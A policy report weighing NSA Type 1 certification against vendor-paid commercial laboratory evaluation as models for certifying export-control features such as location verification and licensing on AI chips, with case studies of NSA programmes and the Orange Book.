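# Government evaluation and commercial laboratory certification of high-assurance hardware, as models for AI chips

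## What is to be certified, against whom, and by whom

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and other countries of concern, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Officials have few ways to tell where a chip is after it leaves the exporter, so researchers and legislators have proposed building controls into the chip itself. These would make it prove its location on request, record how much work it does, or stop working without a valid licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check.

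If a manufacturer tells the regulator that nobody can defeat the location check in its newest chip, someone else should also test that claim, because the manufacturer wants to sell the chip. But the regulator may employ nobody who can take a modern processor apart. Governments have long faced the same problem with encryption equipment and other security devices, and they have two main ways of dealing with it. A government agency can examine the device, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) does for equipment that protects classified information. Or, in what this report calls a commercial laboratory scheme, the vendor can choose and pay an accredited private laboratory, whose report an official body then reviews. Which of them suits an AI chip depends on what the chip has to do and who will try to stop it from doing that.

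### Governance features and the parts they rest on

A governance feature is a function in an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) that lets an outside party verify or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Most proposals are for location verification, usage metering or renewable licences.

Location verification relies on the speed of light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time *t* must come from a distance of at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A ten-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres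 of the server, or about 1,000 if the signal runs through optical fibre, where light is slower. Using several servers narrows the area down. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates timing as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

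Usage metering counts what the chip does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing an analysis by the US research organisation RAND, reports that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. These counts become useful to a regulator once the chip signs them, because the signature shows which device produced them. A rule requiring developers to report very large training runs could then rely on the signed counts. O'Gara and colleagues point out that, however secure the chips are, their owner can get round this by spreading the work over several data centres, so that no single set of readings covers all of it.

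A renewable licence is a cryptographic permission that expires. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), it expires after a set time or amount of computation, and the chip then slows down or stops. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a related design that blocks the chip unless its owner regularly installs an approved firmware update, for example every three months. Nvidia objects to such controls, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* describes built-in kill switches as single points of failure. CNAS in effect replies that a licence with a known expiry date gives nobody the power to switch a chip off at will.

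All of these features use the same few parts. The device key is a secret number unique to one chip. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. With secure boot, the chip checks its firmware for the manufacturer's signature each time it starts, and runs only firmware that has it. Attestation is a signed report from the chip about its state, such as which firmware it is running. Tamper protection is anything that hinders or reveals a physical attack. An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), separates tamper-evident designs, which show permanent traces of an attack, from tamper-proof ones, which are meant to withstand it. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that responds to intrusion by wiping the chip's secrets and permanently disabling the chip, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

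If one of these parts fails, the others seldom make up for it. Nobody can beat the physical limits that a location check's timing relies on, but the server only times whichever device holds the key. An owner who reads the key out of a chip in Shanghai could load it into a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every challenge promptly while the real chip kept working in Shanghai. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats key extraction as the main security issue for location checks of this kind. A failure of secure boot is nearly as bad, because altered firmware could sign false meter readings with a genuine key. Whether a regulator can trust a chip's reported location thus depends mostly on whether anyone can extract the key from the chip or make the chip misuse it.

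### Evaluation, certification and assurance

Evaluation is the technical examination and testing of a product's security by someone other than its maker. Certification is the official statement, based on an evaluation, that the product meets stated requirements. The regulator wants assurance, which is justified confidence that the security works as the maker claims. A chip can offer little assurance despite a long list of security functions if nobody competent has tried to break them, or despite a certificate if the requirements left out the attack that matters. The H100 has a protected mode that isolates a customer's data during processing, but according to CNAS's working paper, this mode cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. A certificate that held the H100 strictly to its designers' aims could therefore be accurate but useless to an export-control official.

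Evaluators do two kinds of work. In functional testing, they check that a feature works when nobody interferes with it. For example, they put the chip in a known place, send the ping and check whether the measured distance is right, or they let a licence expire and check whether the chip stops. The list of tests is finite, and two competent laboratories should get the same results. In adversarial testing, evaluators try to make the feature fail, and there is no natural point at which to stop. A successful attack shows that the feature can be defeated, but a failure to find one shows only that these evaluators could not do it with the equipment and time they had.

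Public argument about AI chips often conflates whether a manufacturer can build a security feature with whether a smuggler with a good laboratory can defeat it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports one such dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the proposed tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting, in private technical discussions, with "yeah, of course we can do this." Both remarks concern whether tracking can be built, and Foster's account leaves open whether a smuggler could defeat it.

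The same caution applies to research results. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel accept that someone with physical access may extract a chip's key, and propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is a good functional result, but an evaluator would still have to find out how hard the fingerprints are to forge.

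### The state attacker

How hard evaluators should try depends on the attacker they are simulating. The most widely applicable scale for this is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on the theft of AI models that draws on interviews with 32 experts. It sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", which mark points along a continuum. The report's figures are upper limits for a single operation.

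| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal group, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
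| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reproduces the definitions unchanged. State attackers are intelligence services or state-backed bodies with large budgets, specialist laboratories and years to work, and they correspond to OC4 and OC5. The leading cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a regulator can't dismiss attacks at that level as rare. Success against criminals also doesn't show that a defence would stop a state, because eight of the 38 attack methods that RAND listed are probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 and within reach of OC4 or OC5.

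RAND warns against judging security by what an attack would cost from scratch, because states develop their tools once and use them many times. The same warning applies to attack potential, a score some commercial schemes use for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. Reuse matters even more for chips, because each design is manufactured in very large numbers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a researcher at IAPS on smuggled shipments of as many as 10,000 processors. Spread over one such shipment, a full OC4 budget of $10 million comes to $1,000 a chip. However, the budget can be spread this way only if the attack is easy to repeat. A firmware flaw may open every chip at once, whereas a method that needs a week under an electron microscope for each key may never be worthwhile. An evaluator therefore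 has to estimate the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of repeating it.

Defeating some features also takes fewer broken chips than defeating others. To hide 10,000 chips from a location check, the owner must deal with 10,000 keys. But if a feature limits how many chips can work together, a few compromised devices could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate, as O'Gara and colleagues observe.

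Outsiders know little about state attackers. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what attackers up to OC3 can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A laboratory that works only from published attacks will therefore probably underestimate such attackers. This is a reason to use evaluators with access to secret intelligence, although outsiders cannot then check their reasoning.

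### The hostile holder

RAND mostly considered a foreign state that has to steal from another country's company without being noticed. A state that already has the chip doesn't face this difficulty. A hostile holder is a person or state that possesses the device and wants to defeat its protections, and much of the comparison between certification schemes depends on whether they account for this opponent.

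The NSA grants its Type 1 designation to devices such as military encryptors, whose users want them to work. A soldier carrying one keeps it locked up, follows the instructions and reports it if it goes missing, and the enemy mostly sees only the encrypted traffic. Guards and procedures therefore protect the device along with its hardware. A governance feature on an AI chip, however, constrains whoever holds the chip. The operator of a smuggled chip will report nothing, and can keep it in a laboratory indefinitely, feed it the wrong voltages, cut it open, and ruin a few dozen others for practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of verification methods, notes that the inspected party's own chips help to verify that party's compliance, and that already common security features would have to be "unusually secure" for this purpose.

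Hostile holders can be private parties as well as states. A reseller who strips the tracking from a few servers is a hostile holder, perhaps on an OC2 budget, and CNAS's 2024 report on governable chips counts any company that tries to evade the rules as an adversary. State attackers do not always hold the device, as when an intelligence service attacks an embassy's encryptor from across the street. The hard case for AI chips is a state that holds the chips and wants to remove their restrictions.

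Existing products fall well short of that case. CNAS reports that the kind of commercial security features governance would use are not typically built to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. Nvidia has developed location software, which The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* says will come first to Blackwell chips because they have more security features for attestation than earlier generations. The customer installs the software, so it suits an honest data centre that wants to keep track of its stock, but a smuggler can leave it out unless some rule or mechanism makes it compulsory.

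Not every use, however, needs a chip that can withstand attack by a state. Where inspectors can visit occasionally, CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough, since the owner would have to explain any marks. A location check that a determined state could beat may still be worth having against ordinary smugglers. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that location checks would produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on evading them, though how much smuggling this would deter is unknowable. A certificate for such a chip would have to state which attacker the evaluators had in mind, because the word "secure" alone would mislead.

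### Four measures and two questions

Certification schemes differ in how far they can support such a statement. The first thing to compare is the depth of their adversarial testing, meaning how many weeks the evaluators spend on attacks, how many sample chips they may destroy, and how much of the design they can read. The evaluators' expertise is a separate measure, because a beginner can spend a year on a chip and miss what a specialist would see in a week. If the chip must resist a state attacker, the relevant expertise includes knowledge of unpublished attack methods.

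Throughput is the number of evaluations a scheme completes in a given time. Manufacturers regularly release new chips and revise firmware even more often, so a slow scheme may certify products that customers no longer buy. Cost includes the evaluators' fees, the manufacturer's engineers assigned to help them, and sales lost during the wait for certification. These measures conflict because few people can attack a modern processor, and each month they spend on one chip delays the evaluation of the next.

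The evaluator's incentives also depend on who pays it. A laboratory chosen and paid by a vendor has reason to please that vendor, which can take its next product elsewhere. A publicly funded agency doesn't have that incentive, but it also has less reason to work quickly. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) identifies a similar conflict of interest in the daily running of location checks, and recommends that a third party certified by the US export-control office operate the servers.

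Who must trust the result matters at least as much. For export controls, it may be enough for one government to trust the evaluation, so a secret report from its own agency would do. Under an agreement between rival states, each side would have to believe that the other cannot tamper with the chips and that the chips contain nothing hidden that works against their owner. Petrie and colleagues therefore want designs that anyone can audit, and firmware updates that take effect only when a quorum of the parties has signed them. An NSA certificate might satisfy Washington but alarm everyone else. The agency was behind the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in back door for government officials, and Transformer reports that the Chinese authorities have already raised questions about the security of Nvidia's processors. The evaluators who know most about how a state would attack a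 chip are likely to work for a state, so its rivals have good reason to doubt them.

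## NSA Type 1 certification

Type 1 certification is the clearest case of a government agency doing its own examination of a security device. NSA engineers set the requirements, review the design and decide whether the product passes. The NSA also oversees the secret keys the product needs in service. Anyone who wants to copy this arrangement for AI chips has to work out how much of its security comes from the evaluation and how much from the keys, guards and record-keeping around the device.

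### The term and its successor

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets minimum rules for protecting the US government's military and classified systems. Its *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2006) defines a Type 1 product as cryptographic equipment, or a component of it, that the NSA has certified for encrypting and decrypting classified information "when appropriately keyed". The vendor must develop it using the NSA's established procedures and NSA-approved algorithms. Type 2 products protect sensitive unclassified information, Type 3 products follow commercial standards, and Type 4 products are commercial goods that no agency has certified for government use.

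"Type 1" indicates only which information the NSA will entrust to a product. Unlike a rating by attack potential, it does not indicate how strong an attack the product should withstand. The NSA presumably has particular attackers in mind, but the definition does not mention them. The definition also includes the condition "when appropriately keyed." CNSS separately defined a Type 1 key as one whose generation and distribution the NSA oversees, so the certificate covers the device only in combination with keys from the NSA's system.

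The 2015 edition no longer has the Type 1 entry. CNSS (2015) explained in the foreword that it had removed many outdated or unnecessary terms, but did not single out Type 1. The successor term is *NSA-approved product*, whose definition is reproduced in the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency behind the government's civilian encryption standards. The wording is almost the same as in 2006, including the reference to the NSA's procedures and algorithms, but it omits the remark that such products are for systems needing the most stringent protection. Vendors and programme managers still use the term "Type 1".

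### Admission by government need

A vendor can get a Type 1 evaluation only if a government agency sponsors the product or the vendor persuades the NSA that government customers would benefit from it, so paying for the evaluation is not enough.

The second case is the NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program* (COMSEC means communications security), which the agency described in ten steps on a web page last reviewed in April 2012. The vendor contacts the NSA's business office and completes the agency's questionnaire about the product. The NSA then decides whether there is a business case. If there is, the vendor submits a detailed proposal, the NSA reviews its technology and market, and the product enters the programme. The two sides then sign a legal agreement. They carry out a security evaluation in the ninth step, and the tenth is certification. The first eight steps therefore determine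 whether the NSA will take the product on, and on what terms. The agency said it was selective because it had "limited IA resources" (IA means information assurance), which it applied to the products that would do most to make good, inexpensive secure communications widely available to the government.

Under this programme, the NSA contributes standards, algorithms, guidance and the evaluation, while the company designs and manufactures the product. The other route, the User Partnership Program, starts with an agency that needs a particular device. According to a task list from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that advises the US government on space programmes, the agency's programme office signs a memorandum with the NSA in the earliest phase of a development programme, setting out which services it needs and what funding they require. It then signs a User Partnership Agreement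 for each product that it develops and wants certified. The agency contracts and pays for the development, while the NSA sets the security requirements, evaluates the product against them and authorises its use. According to the CNSS glossary, this authorisation holds for the user's specific application, so an agency with a different use can't assume that it applies.

The Department of Defense's standing instruction, *Communications Security* (2021), still includes both programmes and makes the NSA the central purchasing authority for such equipment. A vendor in this position can't seek out a lenient evaluator, but neither the vendor nor the agency that needs the device can go elsewhere if the NSA is slow.

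Neither route fits an AI chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia, because the buyer is not a US agency and the manufacturer can sell the chip without the NSA's help. To have the NSA evaluate governance features, the US government would have to decide that restraining a foreign customer is a national security need, just as equipping its own forces is.

### From requirements to certificate

NSA evaluators become involved long before there is anything to test. Early in a project, the programme office, the device's maker and the contractor who will build it into a larger system agree on a Technical Security Requirements Document. Aerospace Corporation wants engineers to be able to trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and each part of the design to the requirement it serves. The contractors also have to plan staff and time for the documentation, since the NSA must approve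 it.

Evaluators need to be involved early because some security properties depend on the physical layout. In an encryptor, designers keep "red" circuits, which carry unencrypted secrets, apart from "black" circuits, which carry only encrypted data. This separation extends to the power supply, grounding and cable routing, so it can affect how equipment fits into a rack. If evaluators first saw the finished product, they could still reject a bad layout, but replacing it would be expensive. The same holds for an AI chip, where changing the silicon means manufacturing a new version.

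As the design progresses, it goes through NSA technical review boards, where the agency and the contractors settle disagreements and fill gaps in the documentation. Aerospace Corporation says that both the disagreements and the gaps can cause delays. One such review covered a radio for aircraft and ships under the Joint Tactical Radio System, a Pentagon programme for largely software-defined radios. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin AMF JTRS Moves Toward Completion of NSA CDR* reports that, according to Lockheed Martin, the NSA had "conditionally" recognised the completion of the radio's critical design, the stage at which the detailed design should be ready to build. Some work remained, but the company could learn of it before production.

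Evaluators also analyze failures. CNSS defined security fault analysis as an assessment, usually of hardware, that determines a device's security properties when a fault occurs. For example, if a component that routes data into the encryption circuit gets stuck, that single fault could make the device send the data unencrypted. A better design might stop transmitting or erase its keys. This analysis is also useful against a hostile holder, who can cause faults on purpose by disturbing the voltage or the clock. However, the public definition doesn't specify whether evaluators consider only parts that break by chance, or also an attacker who chooses when to cause a fault and tries thousands of times.

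Hardware and software also undergo security tests during development, called certification test and evaluation. The vendor does much of the work, because the Department of Defense requires it to complete the technical reports that certification depends on, together with an NSA certification manager. The NSA may need more than one round of assessment. Defense Daily reports that the NSA assessed one radio waveform, the software that determines how a radio transmits, in December 2011 and completed a "delta" assessment, which covers changes, in June 2012. Those six months include any time the developers spent making changes, so they do not measure how fast the NSA works.

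The NSA stays involved after certification. Under CNSS's 2006 rules, the NSA had to approve modifications to equipment developed under its own procurement programme, and it also approved minor repairs that left the equipment's original characteristics unchanged. Certificates also eventually lapse, and the Department of Defense tells its component organisations to field replacements before the NSA decertifies a product. These requirements are manageable for an encryptor that changes little over many years, but an AI chip's manufacturer revises its firmware far more often. Under the same rules, it would have to wait for NSA approval of each revision, at least for the firmware that protects the governance feature.

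### What the evaluators examine

The first subject of evaluation is cryptography. The NSA approves the algorithms, some public and some classified, and checks whether the product uses them properly. The second subject, functional security, covers the rest of the device's intended behaviour, such as whether unencrypted (red) and encrypted (black) data stay separate and whether keys are gone after the operator erases them. The evaluation also covers three other subjects, which official documents describe in less detail.

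CNSS's 2006 glossary lists QUADRANT as the code name for technology that protects encryption equipment against physical tampering, but does not describe how the technology works. The Pentagon uses a related term, "anti-tamper", for weapons and other defence systems, and the 2015 glossary gives its purpose as deterring or delaying exploitation. Delay is very useful when an army can change its keys the day after losing a radio, but much less useful against a hostile holder of AI chips, who can take their time.

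TEMPEST is the code name for the study and control of unintended signals that leak from equipment and might reveal what it is processing. The 2015 glossary distinguishes three levels of certified equipment by how well they contain classified signals. It also defines a zone of control around equipment, where officials consider it impractical to exploit the emissions or have the legal authority to find and remove anyone who tries. TEMPEST protection thus relies partly on keeping listeners at a distance. A hostile holder can put a probe directly on the chip, so a device with excellent TEMPEST results might still reveal its key.

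Someone could tamper with a well-designed product during manufacturing or distribution. CNSS defined a trusted foundry as a chip factory that offers extra assurance against tampering with the parts it makes, and trusted distribution as a method of protecting security components from modification in transit. These definitions do not establish that every Type 1 product comes from a trusted foundry. The Department of Defense makes the NSA responsible for deciding when foreign firms may integrate or install certified equipment.

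The public documents list the steps of the evaluation, the responsible offices and the subjects it covers, but they give little idea of its depth. They do not give details of how many weeks evaluators spend attacking a device, how many samples they destroy, what resources they assume an attacker has, or what share of products fail. Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series*, a white paper from a company that sells storage equipment to the armed forces, describes the detailed requirements as classified, which would explain these omissions. The NSA's access to secret intelligence probably makes its attacks better informed than a commercial laboratory's, but the agency publishes no results that would let anyone check.

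### Keys and custody

The NSA grants Type 1 certification on the assumption that rules governing the device throughout its life will make an attack difficult. CNSS's definition of communications security covers both cryptography and the physical security of equipment and keys, and a large administration exists to provide it.

As CNSS described the system in 2015, keys travel through four tiers. A central facility under NSA oversight produces them and keeps the top-level records. The military services have their own systems for registering accounts and generating keys for large networks. Below these, local accounts manage a unit's keys and equipment. At the bottom tier, people who have signed for a portable loading device use it to put keys into the encryptors. CNSS requires two-person integrity for some of this material, meaning that nobody may handle it alone. Curtiss-Wright notes that some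 certified storage encryptors generate their own keys, so the chain varies by product.

Because the keys are separate from the device, the damage from losing a device can be limited. Some encryptors cannot use their stored keys without a removable ignition key. An operator in danger of capture can "zeroize" the device, erasing its keys. If a device is lost with its keys still inside, the authorities can replace the keys in all the others. An enemy who extracts the old key may still be able to read messages recorded while it was in use, but can no longer use the device to get into the network.

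The equipment must also be accounted for. Much of it is classed as controlled cryptographic items, which are unclassified but which the government tracks through a special material control system. The Department of Defense requires its components to account for these items, train their users and maintain procedures for emergencies and destruction. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024) lists 22 central offices of record across the US government, seven of them in the Department of Defense. The inspectors reviewed the policies of all seven and observed storage and shipping at sites in Hawaii and South Korea under three of them. They found that all seven complied with the rules and made no recommendations.

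That finding is reassuring about procedure, but it does not show how many items went missing. The inspectors published only a short summary because the full report contains restricted information.

The rules can also be looser when the device contains fewer secrets. CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) created a less strictly controlled class of products for protecting information up to the SECRET level. NIST's *cryptographic high value product (CHVP)* defines the class as approved products that contain only unclassified components and algorithms. These products are not controlled items when they hold no key. An enemy who stole one without a key would gain no national secret, so the strict rules can focus on the keys.

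A hostile holder of an AI chip will not follow such custody rules, and the device key stays in the chip permanently. A regulator can stop accepting signatures from a stolen key, much as the army replaces the key of a lost radio. But the lost radio can then no longer read new messages, whereas the AI chip keeps computing unless some other mechanism stops it. Even if the NSA gave the chip the same technical examination as an encryptor, the certificate would offer less assurance, because the chip would lack the custody rules that help protect an encryptor.

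### Cost and duration

Few figures have been published on the price of Type 1 encryption. The best-known estimate, from defence journalist Sandra Erwin's *Military radios get security at a steep price*, is $4,000 to $5,000 per radio. This old figure is a poor guide to today's prices, as it dates from a time when the NSA had authorised only two suppliers of the encryption engines. It is also unclear how much of the price paid for security. The industry executives in Erwin's article blamed the limited supply, and two suppliers with a captive customer can charge more than their costs. Certification may have raised the price indirectly by keeping competitors out.

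In a more recent example, from Curtiss-Wright, two Type 1 encryptors account for 19% of the total cost of a military storage unit. The first government customer usually pays for an encryptor's development and certification, and later customers can buy the finished product without paying for these again. Radio makers can save in a similar way by sharing a component. Defense Daily's *NSA Certifies GD's AIM II Cryptographic Module For Use In JTRS* describes a General Dynamics module that the NSA certified, up to the top secret level, for several handheld, backpack, airborne and maritime radios. This model would be attractive for AI chips because a separate security module that stays the same from one chip generation to the next would need a full evaluation less often than the chip around it. Evaluators would still have to check how each new chip connects to the module, to make sure the chip's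 owner couldn't bypass it.

Curtiss-Wright quotes an unnamed developer's figure of 18 months to two years for development and certification together, so the figure does not show how long the NSA takes. Curtiss-Wright also has a commercial interest, since it sells both Type 1 storage and the main alternative, which replaces the single Type 1 device with two layers of commercial encryption. Audits and programme records are better evidence, and the two best-documented cases show how hard it is to tell who caused a delay.

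### The ground radio that passed too late

The Pentagon launched the Joint Tactical Radio System in 1997 to replace hundreds of incompatible radio types with a family of software-based radios. Boeing developed the version for army vehicles, the Ground Mobile Radio. It was meant to carry classified traffic across a network that rearranged itself as the vehicles moved.

In September 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that such open networks with many potential users had created an unprecedented need for security. This had led to an NSA certification process that GAO called "lengthy, technically challenging, and still evolving". The last of these criticisms is the most serious for the NSA, because if the process was still changing while Boeing was designing the radio, some of the delay would have arisen however well the company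 did its work. The Pentagon restructured the programme that year. GAO later reported that the restructuring had dropped or postponed several requirements and added considerable time and money.

The radios still lacked certification two years later. According to Nextgov's *Defense radio program not fully tested, GAO reports* (2008), GAO auditors found that the radios were delayed because they lacked both security certification and mature technology. These causes overlap, since the NSA cannot finish evaluating a radio before its designers finish it.

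The NSA certified the ground radio on March 23, 2012, according to *The First JTRS Wideband Networking Waveform (WNW)-capable Radio System Approved* (2012), an announcement by the programme's own office, JPEO JTRS. Defense Daily reported that the programme's cancellation took effect eight days later, on March 31.

It would be easy to blame the NSA for this, but the decision to cancel dated from the year before, and a later study points elsewhere. Arena, Blickstein and colleagues (2014), in *DoD and Commercial Advanced Waveform Developments and Programs with Multiple Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, compared the radio and its networking software with LTE, the commercial standard for fourth-generation mobile phones. Four differences stood out:

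- The Pentagon spent far less on research and development than the phone industry, which spent at least four times as much and more likely 10 to 24 times.
- LTE's developers improved an existing system in stages, while the Pentagon tried to invent a new one and its underlying technologies at once.
- The Pentagon split hardware and software between two programmes and expected a complete system at the end, so integration problems may have come to light too late.
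- Its rules on intellectual property may have kept useful technology out.

NSA certification is not on this list. LTE never had to pass it, so if certification had been a main reason for the radio's troubles, it should have stood out in a comparison with LTE. But the study was about development costs and technical risk. It did not try to measure how long the radio spent with the NSA, and nobody has published such a measurement. Certification probably added to the delay of a radio that was already in deep trouble. Field tests had not shown its network working with more than 30 radios, while a single LTE base station could serve over 1,000 devices. The NSA evaluated whether the radio kept secrets, so its certificate did not address whether the army could use it.

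### Link 16 and the customer's share

In the other case, most of the known delay came after the design work. Link 16 is a jam-resistant data link that gives aircraft, ships and ground forces of the United States, NATO and others a common picture of the battlefield. Its encryption was ageing, and the NSA's standards required something newer. The Department of Defense's *MIDS December 2012 SAR*, a programme report on the terminals that use the link, records a September 2012 contract for the company ViaSat to develop a new encryption module for the older terminals at a fixed price of $5.5 million. The contract included production of about 10,000 modules.

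In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made the change compulsory. ASDNews' *Fresh Tactics* (2019) explains that users had to move their terminals to a new cryptographic subsystem by 2022. The Air Force missed the January 1 deadline.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave his reasons at a congressional hearing in April 2022, which Avionics International covered in *US Air Force Addresses High Cost of NGAD, Link 16 Cryptographic Modernization*. He admitted that the service had neglected the problem during 20 years of fighting opponents who could not threaten its data links. He said it had only recently provided the money and was replacing whole radios, which take time to order and deliver. A manager at BAE Systems, one of the companies that make the new terminals, said that they had finished designing and developing the new encryption and that every terminal they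 made now included it.

Neither man blamed the NSA, and both said the remaining work was buying and installing equipment. Both had an interest in presenting it that way, and Kendall kept most of the details for a closed session, so an undisclosed certification problem is possible. C4ISRNET's *House cyber panel seeks review of delayed Air Force Link 16 upgrade* (2022) reports that a House subcommittee directed GAO to examine the upgrade's status and find ways to speed it up.

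The job was difficult partly because of its scale. According to the BAE manager, the two main kinds of terminal were on 40 types of platform, in a programme with more than 50 participating countries. A new certificate does not improve the terminals already in service until someone takes each aircraft out of use and changes its equipment. The Department of Defense's 2021 instruction seems intended for such cases, since it calls for electronics designed for routine update or replacement instead of fixed configurations that last more than a decade. A regulator would face the same problem with a hardware flaw in an AI chip, and could not order the owners of smuggled chips to bring them in.

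### The next change of algorithms

The NSA now faces a larger replacement. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most systems use to agree on keys and check signatures, so the agency wants to move to algorithms that should resist one. Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, gives the default dates for national security systems. New purchases must be quantum-resistant from 2027, all equipment should support the new algorithms by 2030, and all systems should be using them in 2031. These dates are not specific to Type 1 devices, and some product lines may receive their own timetable.

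If developing and certifying a device takes about 18 months to two years, a device started in March 2026, when Stern presented these dates, would be ready between September 2027 and March 2028. Purchases in 2027 therefore depend largely on products that were already in development in March 2026. Stern also asks for quantum-resistant signatures in the hardware root of trust, the part of a device on which secure boot relies. If a chip can check only older, quantum-vulnerable signatures when it starts, updating the rest of the firmware will not fix that weakness. Before finalizing a design, manufacturers of AI chips with governance features also have to decide whether its root of trust will support quantum-resistant signatures.

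It is hard to judge from outside whether the NSA has enough evaluators for all this, since it does not appear to publish how many it has or how long they take on average. There is a sign of strain in a related field, "quantifiable assurance", which is the Pentagon's effort to base trust in the microelectronics it buys on measurable evidence. The Pentagon relies on the NSA to analyse threats for this effort, and the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that officials either identify the resources the NSA needs for this role or find another defence organisation that can fill it. The work is close to what certifying an AI chip would require, and it would compete for the same kind of specialist. The NSA also once used its own staff to evaluate commercial computer systems, before it handed that work to private laboratories.

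## The US handover of product evaluation from NSA staff to commercial laboratories

Between 1984 and the late 1990s, NSA staff evaluated commercial operating systems and similar products at no charge to vendors. Private laboratories then took over most of this work, and each vendor chose and paid its own. Because the US has tried both models on ordinary commercial products, its experience is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of them.

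Any difference between the NSA and laboratory periods could come from something other than the choice of evaluator. The criteria changed along with the evaluators, and firewalls and other network products overtook operating systems among the products evaluated. From July 2002, a federal policy required national security systems to use evaluated products, which raised demand. The laboratories also never took over the most demanding evaluations.

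### The Orange Book

The NSA's programme grew out of defence agencies' need to let people with different security clearances use the same computer without seeing each other's secrets. In the 1970s, the Air Force and other agencies paid contractors to build operating systems that could do this, with little lasting success. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes how the Pentagon then decided to publish criteria and have commercial vendors build products to meet them. In 1981 the Pentagon founded a computer security centre within the NSA, and in August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

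The Orange Book had seven classes:

- **D** was for products that failed to reach any higher class.
- **C1 and C2** let users decide who could read their files. C2 also required a record of what each user did.
- **B1** required the system to label data by classification and enforce the labels, so that a user with a secret clearance could not open a top secret file even if its owner wanted to share it.
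- **B2** added a formal model of the security policy and an analysis of covert channels, which are hidden paths that a program could use to leak data.
- **B3** required the part of the system that enforces the policy to be small enough for evaluators to analyse and test.
- **A1** added no functions, but the developers had to specify the design in mathematical language and prove that it met its requirements.

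Each class combined a list of functions with a level of assurance, and a product had to have every function on the list. Buyers could therefore compare products easily, and a vendor couldn't leave out a function that worked badly. But vendors also had to build functions their customers might never use.

None of the Orange Book's classes countered direct tampering with the hardware, according to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1996). Where tampering was a realistic threat, the owner had to address it through physical protection or procedures. Even an A1 rating would therefore be no evidence that an AI chip could protect its key from a hostile holder in a foreign laboratory.

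### How NSA staff evaluated a product

The NSA rated products against the Orange Book through its Trusted Product Evaluation Program. As with Type 1 equipment, vendors could not get an evaluation just by being willing to pay for it. Under the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, the NSA considered a product's market share, whether defence or intelligence agencies needed it, and the vendor's finances. The vendor also had to be a US company. By law the programme could directly evaluate only products intended to protect classified information, and it generally turned away products submitted for a rating of C1 or lower.

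After the NSA accepted a proposal, its evaluators checked whether the design and documents were complete, and sometimes advised the vendor on how to improve them. A team of about five then spent seven to ten days, usually at the vendor's site, deciding whether the product was ready for evaluation. If it was, the evaluation could begin as soon as evaluators were free.

The vendor first taught the team how the product worked internally. The team analysed the design of its hardware and software, and presented its findings and test plans to a review board. The team then ran the vendor's tests and some of its own. After the board met a second time, NSA managers decided whether to add the product to the official list. The programme also published a final report with the team's analysis, though sometimes long after the rating.

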